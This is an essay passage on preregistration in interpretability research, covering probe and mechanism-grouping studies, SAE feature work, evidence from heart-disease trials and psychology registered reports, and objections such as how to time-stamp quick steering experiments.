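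Failed predictions can also be informative. One researcher proposed that a transformer keeps information in its activations only if predicting the next token requires it. In a maze, the next step depends only on the current cell and the goal. Before training a small model on mazes, the researcher therefore predicted, in a public repository, that a probe for the starting cell would do at most 0.10 better on the trained model than on an untrained one. The actual difference was 0.15.

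The researcher then revised the hypothesis to allow for models copying parts of the input forward, and registered two more predictions for a model of web server logs. The size of the first request would be present, and a running count of large responses would not. The first prediction held, with a difference of 0.17. The second failed, with a difference of 0.29, or 0.22 after a control for position that the researcher added later. The maze result isn't evidence for the revised hypothesis, because it prompted the revision. Without the dated predictions, it would be hard to tell which results had tested an idea and which had prompted it.

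In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Mayner studied a technique that splits a network's weights into small pieces and groups the pieces into mechanisms. Mayner expected Fisher cosine, which compares the pieces' effects on the output, to group them best, and registered it as the primary method. The alternative was coactivation, which measures the extent to which the network needs the pieces on the same inputs. On 20 published networks, coactivation scored 0.99 and Fisher cosine scored −0.01, where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance.

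On another set of 27 artificial examples, Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and coactivation scored about zero. A team without a plan could have presented this as its main result. But Mayner had decided beforehand that coactivation would count as a working rival only if it scored at least 0.60 at distinguishing pairs from the same mechanism from other pairs. Coactivation scored 0.47 on that test, so Mayner does not claim a win for Fisher cosine on these examples.

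The plan also included a test on a language model with 67 million parameters, using different documents for selection and testing. The available data did not record which document each passage came from, so Mayner reported no verdict on that question. Mayner then wrote a separate protocol for an amended question and chose the number of groups on validation data before opening the test data, on which coactivation again performed best.

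*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study of SAE features in Gemma, found the opposite of what the team had predicted. Cases like this suggest that a written plan can lead people to publish results they didn't want, although they don't include teams that registered a plan and then published nothing.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

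Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported almost half of the trials as successes. A trial of a useless treatment with 26 unrelated outcomes would have about the same chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one of them.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation, because the use of placebos had hardly changed.

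Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 registered reports from the same period. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think this gap is plausibly due to less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports. The comparison can't separate these two effects, because registered reports both fix the analysis in advance and guarantee publication. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

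Preregistration without guaranteed publication may do much less. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, leaving out registered reports. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered group and 68% in the other. The preregistered studies more often included a calculation of the sample size needed (55% compared with 23%), and their median sample was almost twice as large. Larger samples should detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the finding. None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register, so the effect of registration itself remains uncertain.

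### Objections

Some researchers worry that a plan leaves no room for discovery. *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a dispute at a psychology conference, where some speakers suggested that exploratory model building gains little from preregistration. Gelman and Loken agree that good scientists refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and say they often do so themselves. This is a good argument against registering a feature search, but a weak one against registering the test that follows. In the running example, the plan covers only the last 4,000 answers, so the researchers can do anything they like with the first 100,000.

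Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model, and that a plan doesn't strengthen a weak link. They are right that a plan can't fix a bad measure, such as a grader that scores rambling as uncertainty. In Mahale's study, for example, one registered test measured whether the statements about circuits disagreed more than the circuits' behaviour did, and it passed easily. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the difference fell short of the registered threshold at six of ten sizes. Mahale reports both results because the registered one alone would be misleading.

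The broader argument is less convincing for feature searches. Lakens (2025) quotes Szollosi and colleagues as saying that statistical problems become irrelevant because theories dictate which comparisons are necessary. No existing theory specifies which of 1,000 features should make a model express uncertainty, so the choice comes from a ranking that is mostly noise. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of their paper, defends preregistration as harm reduction, a modest claim that is easier to support.

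A more practical objection is that steering experiments are too quick for registration to prove much. A drug company can't secretly complete a five-year trial before registering it, but a team could collect 4,000 short answers in an afternoon, see that the test passes, and then file the plan. The date on a public registry therefore can't prove that the plan came before the results.

The team can solve this by using test data it could not have had in advance. It can register a large pool of prompts and select from it with a random number that nobody knows yet, such as the following week's lottery result. Or someone outside the team can write the prompts and withhold them until the plan is public. Bugaud's rule of registering first and generating the test data afterwards follows the same idea, though outsiders still need evidence that the steps happened in that order.

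When the test uses new prompts, it matters little whether the researchers secretly tried the feature beforehand, because any luck they had on the earlier prompts does not carry over. They could still register the same test of a useless feature five times, with new prompts each time, and publish only a test that passes. At least one would pass 23% of the time. Readers can catch this if the registry makes every plan public, including those that never led to a paper. An outside holder of the prompts can prevent it by letting each team run the test only once.
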